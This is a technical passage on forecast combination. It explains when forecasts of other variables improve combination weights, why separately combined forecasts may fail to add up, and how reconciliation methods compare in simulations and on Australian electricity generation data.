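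Forecasts of other variables do not always improve a combination, even if the combiner knows every covariance. Because their weights sum to zero, they enter the growth combination only as gaps between experts, such as $g_A - g_B$. Adding a multiple of a gap reduces the error variance only if the gap is correlated with the local combination's error. Local weights are therefore optimal if and only if the local combination's error for growth has the same covariance with every expert's inflation error, and the same condition holds for every other pair of variables.

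The example does not meet this condition. The local growth error is 6/7 of A's growth error plus 1/7 of B's, so its covariance with A's inflation error is 6/7 and with B's is zero.

The condition holds if the errors are uncorrelated across variables, since the relevant covariances are then zero. Girolimetto and Di Fonzo show that their formula reduces to the ordinary local weights in this case, and Lavancier and Rochet make the same point. This assumption is implausible for economic variables, because a surprise recession will cause errors in forecasts of both growth and unemployment.

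However, correlation across variables does not by itself make local weights inferior. If a surprise recession is the only link between growth and unemployment, and it affects every expert's forecasts equally, then every expert's growth error has the same covariance with every expert's unemployment error, so the condition holds and the local weights remain the best. Forecasts of other variables help only when the links between variables differ from expert to expert.

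Local weights also lose nothing if the covariances factor into an expert part and a variable part. Suppose the covariance between expert $i$'s error on variable $k$ and expert $j$'s error on variable $l$ is

$$\operatorname{cov}\big(e_i^{(k)}, e_j^{(l)}\big) = a_{ij}\,b_{kl},$$

where the $a_{ij}$ form a matrix $A$ that describes the experts and the $b_{kl}$ describe the variables. The covariance matrix for variable $k$ alone is then $b_{kk}A$. The constant $b_{kk}$ cancels in the formula for the weights, which gives

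$$w = \frac{A^{-1}\mathbf{1}}{\mathbf{1}'A^{-1}\mathbf{1}}$$

for every variable. With these weights, $Aw = \lambda\mathbf{1}$, where $\lambda$ here is $1/(\mathbf{1}'A^{-1}\mathbf{1})$. The covariance between the combined error for variable $k$ and expert $j$'s error for variable $l$ is

$$\sum_{i=1}^{p} w_i a_{ij} b_{kl} = b_{kl}\lambda.$$

The covariance between expert $j$'s error on variable $l$ and the combined error on variable $k$ is the same for every $j$, so using the differences between the experts' forecasts of $l$ cannot improve the combined forecast of $k$.

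For instance, let $A$ contain the variances 4 and 9 and the covariance 3, and let the variable part be 1 for growth, 0.25 for inflation and 0.3 between the two. Inflation errors are then half as large as growth errors, and each expert's errors on the two variables have a correlation of 0.6. The weights are 6/7 and 1/7 for both variables. The combined growth error has the same covariance, 8.1/7 ≈ 1.16, with each expert's inflation error, so the inflation forecasts do not help predict growth despite the high correlation.

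Girolimetto and Di Fonzo work through a special case in which the experts' errors are uncorrelated with one another and every expert has the same covariance matrix across variables. $A$ is then proportional to the identity matrix, so the best weights are equal for all experts and all variables.

The two meanings of "global" differ sharply in the factored case. Sharing forecasts gains nothing there, but sharing errors is exactly right because all the variables have the same best weights. With a correlation of 0.6 between the variables and errors put on the same scale, two records of 20 normal errors are equivalent to about 29 errors on a single variable, rather than 40, because the second record partly repeats the first.

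### Reasons to stay local

If only one variable matters and nobody has collected the same experts' forecasts of other variables, local combination is the only option. If other records exist but the tasks are unrelated, Thompson and colleagues' simulation suggests that common weights can make the combined forecast considerably less accurate once the record is reasonably long. They advise using the intermediate weights unless there is good reason to think the tasks are unrelated or very closely related.

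The number of quantities to estimate is a more serious obstacle to sharing forecasts. With 34 experts and six tasks, local combination requires six covariance matrices with 595 distinct entries each, or 3,570 in total. The full matrix for all 204 forecasts has 20,910. Girolimetto and Di Fonzo reduce this number to 714 by assuming that different experts' errors are uncorrelated and keeping only the covariances between each expert's own errors on different variables. However, this assumption ignores the correlations between experts that Bates and Granger's formula was designed to use.

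The extra weights add noise even in small problems. With three experts and six variables, a local combination has two free weights per variable, and one that uses all the forecasts has twelve. If the errors are normal and there are 40 past errors per forecast, estimating the weights raises the MSE by 5 percent in the local combination and by 44 percent in the larger one. The forecasts of other variables would have to cut the minimum error variance by 27 percent for the larger combination to match the local one. In the example with two experts and two variables, where the possible gain is 10 percent, the larger combination needs about 12 past errors to do so. Lavancier and Rochet likewise warn that estimates of other quantities can make the result worse if they carry little extra information.

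Local combinations are also easier to explain. A weight of 6/7 on expert A means that the combined forecast mostly follows A. In the example that shares forecasts across variables, if A raises the inflation forecast by one percentage point and changes nothing else, the combined growth forecast falls by 0.46 points. This is statistically sound, but it may be hard to explain to a finance minister, because no expert has changed their growth forecast.

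## Why separately combined forecasts need not add up

Many variables obey exact identities. The sales of a firm's regions add up to its total sales, for example. Forecasts are coherent if they satisfy the same linear identities as the outcomes, which is how Athanasopoulos, Hyndman and colleagues (2024), in *Forecast reconciliation*, define the term in a review of the field. For a total $T$ with two parts, coherence means

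$$f_T - f_1 - f_2 = 0.$$

Combined forecasts may not add up when someone needs forecasts of both total sales and sales in each region, and sets the weights for each variable separately. This problem does not arise for someone who combines forecasts of total sales alone, because there are no regional forecasts that have to sum to the total.

### Two coherent experts, one incoherent combination

Suppose two experts, A and B, each forecast both parts and the total. The combiner finds that A has been better at forecasting part 2, B has been better at forecasting the total, and they have been equally good at forecasting part 1. The combiner therefore gives A a weight of 0.8 for part 2, 0.25 for the total and 0.5 for part 1.

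| | Part 1 | Part 2 | Sum of parts | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert A | 60 | 40 | 100 | 100 |
| Expert B | 70 | 20 | 90 | 90 |
| Separate weights | 65 | 36 | 101 | 92.5 |
| Equal weights | 65 | 30 | 95 | 95 |

Each expert's forecasts of the parts add up to that expert's forecast of the total, but the separately combined forecasts of the parts add up to 101, while the combined forecast of the total is 92.5. This mismatch can happen even if each set of weights is the best one for its own variable.

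Let $w_1$, $w_2$ and $w_T$ be the weights on A, and $d_1$ and $d_2$ the amounts by which A's forecasts of the parts exceed B's. The sum of the combined parts then exceeds the combined total by

$$(w_1 - w_T)d_1 + (w_2 - w_T)d_2.$$

In the example, the discrepancy is 0.25 × (−10) + 0.55 × 20 = 8.5. It grows with the differences between the weights and with the disagreement between the experts. It is zero if the experts agree on both parts or if the two terms cancel. It is zero for every possible pair of forecasts only if all three weights are the same.

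### Common weights

With common weights, the combination satisfies any linear identity that every expert satisfies. Write the identity as $\sum_k c_k y^{(k)} = 0$, where the $c_k$ are fixed numbers (1 for the total and −1 for each part in the example). If expert $i$ has the same weight $w_i$ for every variable, then

$$\sum_k c_k \sum_{i=1}^{p} w_i f_i^{(k)} = \sum_{i=1}^{p} w_i \sum_k c_k f_i^{(k)} = 0,$$

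because the inner sum on the right is zero for each expert. The weights can be unequal or negative. They do not even have to sum to one, unless the identity contains a constant. If market shares must add up to 100, for instance, the combined shares add up to 100 times the sum of the weights.

The plain average is therefore coherent if each expert's forecasts are, but only if every expert forecasts every variable. Suppose a third expert forecasts only the total, at 110. The average total rises to 100, while the averages of the parts still add up to 95.

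The medians of the parts need not add up to the median of the total. If the third expert instead forecasts parts of 50 and 45 and a total of 95, the median parts are 60 and 40, which sum to 100, but the median total is 95.

The proof also does not extend to nonlinear identities. If one expert forecasts a price of 10, a quantity of 10 and revenue of 100, and another forecasts 20, 20 and 400, the averages are 15, 15 and 250, but 15 × 15 is 225.

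### The allocation theorem

When the variables are shares of a fixed total, a theorem from Keith Lehrer and Carl Wagner's 1981 book *Rational Consensus in Science and Society* largely rules out nonlinear rules that treat each variable separately and always preserve the total. Wagner's *Arithmetic Probability Pooling* (2014) gives the full proof.

Several people each divide a total of 1 among the same three or more items, with no negative shares. A rule turns their proposals into one allocation, under three conditions:

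- The combined share of an item depends only on the shares that people proposed for that item, though the formula can differ from item to item.
- The combined shares are never negative and always add up to 1, whatever people propose.
- If everyone gives an item nothing, its combined share is zero.

The only rules that meet all three conditions are weighted averages with non-negative weights that sum to one and are the same for every item.

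The main step of the proof is short. Let $x$ be the list of everyone's shares for item 1 and $y$ the list for item 2, with the rest going to item 3. If $g_1$, $g_2$ and $g_3$ are the formulas for the three items,

$$g_1(x) + g_2(y) + g_3(1-x-y) = 1.$$

Now suppose everyone moves their whole share of item 1 to item 2. Item 1 gets nothing, so

$$g_2(x+y) + g_3(1-x-y) = 1.$$

Subtracting one equation from the other gives $g_2(x+y) = g_1(x) + g_2(y)$. Setting $y$ to zero shows that $g_1 = g_2$, and since the choice of items was arbitrary, every item has the same formula $g$. That formula satisfies $g(x+y) = g(x) + g(y)$, and the only non-negative functions that do here are weighted sums. If everyone gives the whole total to one item, its combined share must be 1, so the weights sum to 1.

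In 1984 Aczél, Ng and Wagner dropped the third condition. Without it, the rule can also mix in a fixed allocation that doesn't depend on what people propose, such as last year's market shares. With a finite number of items, some weights can be negative, but each person's weight is still the same for every item.

With only two items, some nonlinear rules also give shares that add up to 1. For a single forecaster, applying $x^2$ to the first item and $1-(1-x)^2$ to the second turns shares of 0.6 and 0.4 into 0.36 and 0.64. In a weighted average, however, each forecaster's weight must still be the same for both items.

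Rounding makes the problem worse. Averaging shares of 50, 30 and 20 percent with shares of 51, 30 and 19 gives 50.5, 30 and 19.5. Rounding halves up turns these into 51, 30 and 20, which add up to 101. Wagner reports a result with Shattuck for shares that can take only a finite set of values, such as whole percentages. The only rules that then meet the first two conditions are to copy the same person's allocation every time or to always use a fixed one.

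The theorem applies to forecasts of market shares or of each fuel's share in electricity generation. It does not cover the sales example, where the total is uncertain, but the discrepancy formula shows that weighted averages need common weights there. Anyone who wants different weights for different variables must therefore let the forecasts of one variable affect the others. Rescaling combined shares to add up to 1 is a simple way to do this, because each final share then depends on all the others.

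### Combining first, then reconciling

Reconciliation adjusts a set of forecasts until they are coherent. Its least-squares form dates back to 1942, when Richard Stone and colleagues used it to adjust national income estimates. The simplest version minimizes the sum of the squared adjustments, which spreads the discrepancy equally. In the example, each part falls by 8.5/3 = 2.83 and the total rises by 2.83, so the forecasts become 62.17, 33.17 and 95.33.

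Equal adjustments are rarely best, because some forecasts are more accurate than others. If the combined forecasts have error variances of 5 for part 1, 2 for part 2 and 10 for the total, and their errors are uncorrelated, each forecast should move in proportion to its error variance. The parts sum to 8.5 more than the total, so the total rises by 10/17 of 8.5, or 5, and the parts fall by 2.5 and 1.

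| | Part 1 | Part 2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecast before reconciling | 65 | 36 | 92.5 |
| After equal adjustments | 62.17 | 33.17 | 95.33 |
| After adjustments by variance | 62.5 | 35 | 97.5 |
| Error variance before reconciling | 5 | 2 | 10 |
| After equal adjustments | 3.56 | 2.56 | 5.22 |
| After adjustments by variance | 3.53 | 1.76 | 4.12 |

Adjusting by variance makes all three forecasts more accurate because it uses extra information, namely that the outcomes will satisfy the identity. The total has two forecasts, the direct one of 92.5 with a variance of 10 and the sum of the parts, 101, with a variance of 7. Reconciling is itself a way of combining forecasts, since the reconciled total of 97.5 is the inverse-variance combination of these two, with a weight of 7/17 on the direct forecast and 10/17 on the sum.

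Equal adjustments improve part 1 and the total but make part 2 worse, because they move its accurate forecast too far. *Optimal forecast reconciliation with time series selection* describes the same pattern in practice, where series with poor initial forecasts improve most and some others can get worse.

### Reconciling first, then combining

The combiner can instead make each expert's forecasts coherent and then combine them with common weights. In the original example, both experts' forecasts are already coherent, so they only need to be combined. If B had forecast a total of 93 with the same parts, equal adjustments would turn B's forecasts into 71, 21 and 92. Averaging these with A's would give 65.5, 30.5 and 96.

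Reconciling first requires every expert to forecast every variable, which excludes most surveys. It also prevents the combiner from giving A more weight on part 2 and B more weight on the total. With equal weights, however, there are no combination weights to estimate.

### One least-squares problem

Girolimetto and Di Fonzo combine and reconcile in a single step. They put every expert's forecasts of every variable into one long column $f$, and look for the coherent set of values $y$ that fits all of them best:

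$$\min_y\; (f - Ky)'\,W^{-1}(f - Ky) \quad\text{subject to}\quad Cy = 0.$$

$K$ is a table of zeros and ones that matches each forecast to its variable. $W$ is the error covariance matrix of all the forecasts, across both experts and variables. Each row of $C$ contains the coefficients of one identity. In the example, with the variables ordered as part 1, part 2 and total, $C$ has the single row (−1, −1, 1).

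Without the constraint, the solution is the generalised least-squares combination

$$\hat y = W_c K'W^{-1}f, \qquad W_c = (K'W^{-1}K)^{-1},$$

where $W_c$ is the error covariance matrix of the combined forecasts. A Lagrange multiplier $\lambda$ for each identity changes this to $y = \hat y - W_cC'\lambda$. Choosing $\lambda$ so that $Cy = 0$ gives the coherent solution,

$$\tilde y = \hat y - W_cC'(CW_cC')^{-1}C\hat y.$$

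The first formula combines the forecasts, and the second projects the result onto the set of coherent values. If $W_c$ is diagonal with variances 5, 2 and 10, the second formula gives the adjustments of −2.5, −1 and +5 above.

With one variable, $K$ is a column of ones, there are no identities, and the first formula reduces to the classical variance-minimising combination. With one expert, $K$ is the identity matrix and the second formula is ordinary reconciliation.

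If the forecasts are unbiased and $W$ is known, no other coherent, unbiased linear combination has a smaller error variance for any variable. Combining each variable locally and then reconciling is generally less accurate, because the first step ignores the covariances between variables. The two approaches give the same result whenever the local weights are the best. In Girolimetto and Di Fonzo's special case where equal weights are best for every variable, reconciling before combining also gives that result, which is the plain average followed by a projection.

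When every expert is coherent, as in the original example, the forecasts of the total add no information and $W$ has no inverse. The combiner can then leave out the forecasts of the total, estimate each part using all the forecasts of both parts, and add the two estimates. This gives the best forecast of the total, because the best linear unbiased estimate of a sum is the sum of the best estimates of its parts. So if the experts are coherent, the best combination that uses all their forecasts is coherent too. Separately combined forecasts need not be, because each ignores the forecasts of the other variables.

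The main difficulty is again the number of covariances in $W$. Girolimetto and Di Fonzo recommend a version that sets the covariances between different experts to zero and shrinks the rest.

### The simulation

Girolimetto and Di Fonzo extended Capistrán and Timmermann's simulation to seven variables: four basic series, two subtotals and a total. They varied the number of experts, the length of the record and the way the experts differed, and ran each design 500 times. The table shows mean absolute errors relative to the plain average for ten equally good experts with 50 past periods. In the second column, experts join, leave and skip periods.

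| Method | Complete panel | Panel with gaps |
|---|---|---|
| Inverse-MSE weights | 1.001 | 1.220 |
| Non-negative covariance-based weights | 1.053 | 1.286 |
| Plain average, then reconcile | 0.980 | 0.945 |
| Inverse-MSE weights, then reconcile | 0.981 | 1.276 |
| Reconcile, then plain average | 0.962 | – |
| Joint method | 0.953 | 0.941 |

When the experts are equally good, local weights cannot help, so the gains come from using the identities. In the panel with gaps, inverse-MSE weights gave 22 percent more error than the plain average, possibly because short records make the weights unreliable. Reconciling the weighted forecasts afterwards did not remove this extra error, but reconciling the plain average was almost as accurate as the joint method.

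The joint method's advantage over reconciling first depends on correlations between an expert's errors on different variables. With four equally good experts and 100 past periods, the joint method scored 0.894 and reconciling first scored 0.915 (lower is better) when the noise in each expert's forecasts was correlated across variables. When the noise was uncorrelated, reconciling first was slightly better, at 0.953 against 0.955.

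The gains also shrink as the panel grows. With 20 experts instead of four, the joint method's score in the correlated case rose from 0.894 to 0.972. In this design, only the experts' individual noise makes their forecasts incoherent, and averaging 20 forecasts removes most of it. The remaining error is mostly a shock that all the experts share, which reconciliation cannot detect because it satisfies the identities.

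The joint method had the smallest error in most of the complete-panel designs, but it did clearly worse when many experts reacted differently to the factors driving the series. With 20 such experts and 200 past periods, non-negative covariance-based weights followed by reconciliation had an error of 0.913, compared with 0.950 for the joint method. The correlations between experts are useful in that case, but the recommended version of the joint method assumes they are zero.

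### Australian electricity

The test on real data used daily electricity generation in Australia, with 15 series for individual sources and eight for totals and subtotals. The experts were three automatic statistical methods. Girolimetto and Di Fonzo began with 140 days of data and forecast one to seven days ahead, moving forward one day at a time for about 220 days. The table gives errors relative to the plain average, averaged over all 23 series:

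| Method | Absolute error, days 1–7 | Squared error, day 1 | Squared error, day 7 | Squared error, days 1–7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best single method | 1.033 | 1.080 | 1.014 | 1.039 |
| Inverse-MSE weights | 0.997 | 0.984 | 1.005 | 1.000 |
| Non-negative covariance-based weights | 1.031 | 1.028 | 1.106 | 1.091 |
| Plain average, then reconcile | 0.993 | 0.988 | 0.996 | 0.989 |
| Inverse-MSE weights, then reconcile | 0.988 | 0.959 | 1.011 | 0.991 |
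| Reconcile, then plain average | 0.992 | 0.983 | 0.991 | 0.986 |
| Joint method, recommended version | 0.984 | 0.948 | 0.999 | 0.981 |
| Joint method, full covariance matrix | 1.027 | 0.991 | 1.109 | 1.071 |

The joint method had 1.6 percent lower absolute error than the plain average. Inverse-MSE weights followed by reconciliation achieved most of that gain, with 1.2 percent lower error. The joint method's clearest improvement was in forecasts one day ahead, where its squared error was 5 percent lower.

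In Girolimetto and Di Fonzo's results, reconciling first had lower squared errors five, six and seven days ahead (0.985, 0.987 and 0.991) than the joint method (0.989, 0.994 and 0.999), although they write that the joint method was the most accurate at every horizon on both measures. One possible reason is that they estimated the covariances from one-day errors and assumed the same pattern held at longer horizons.

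The differences between methods are also small compared with the noise. Girolimetto and Di Fonzo used a statistical procedure that discards methods clearly worse than the best. It kept both the plain average and the joint method for 22 of the 23 series, based on absolute error over all seven days at the 95 percent level.

The covariance-based weights did 9 percent worse than the plain average, although with three methods and at least 140 past errors, estimation noise should raise the squared error by only about 1.5 percent. This is probably because Girolimetto and Di Fonzo computed the weights from the errors that each method made on the data used to fit it, and a flexible method can fit past data closely yet forecast poorly. The version of the joint method with a full covariance matrix used the same kind of errors and also did worse than the plain average.

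### When incoherence matters

Incoherence matters when people use several of the forecasts together. In the sales example, regional managers would order stock for sales of 101 while the finance department budgeted for 92.5. National accountants have a similar problem because they measure gross domestic product from income, expenditure and output, and the three figures must agree. The keynote talk *Forecast reconciliation* (Panagiotelis, 2025) lists Google, IBM, Huawei, Volkswagen and the International Monetary Fund among the organisations that use reconciliation.

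A large discrepancy is also a warning about accuracy. The outcomes will add up, but the combined forecasts of 65, 36 and 92.5 miss doing so by 8.5, so they cannot all be right. Their squared errors will total at least 8.5²/3 ≈ 24.1. Forecasts that do add up can still be badly wrong. Experts A and B both give coherent forecasts, but they disagree by 20 on part 2, so at least one of them must be wrong by 10 or more on that part.

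Incoherence is harmless if each forecast serves a separate decision, or if the discrepancy is tiny compared with the usual forecast errors. Someone who needs only the forecast of part 2 need not care whether it fits a total that nobody will use. That person might still reconcile the forecasts to make part 2's more accurate, but only with a good estimate of the error variances. In the example, adjusting each forecast in proportion to its error variance lowers part 2's error variance from 2 to 1.76, while equal adjustments raise it to 2.56.
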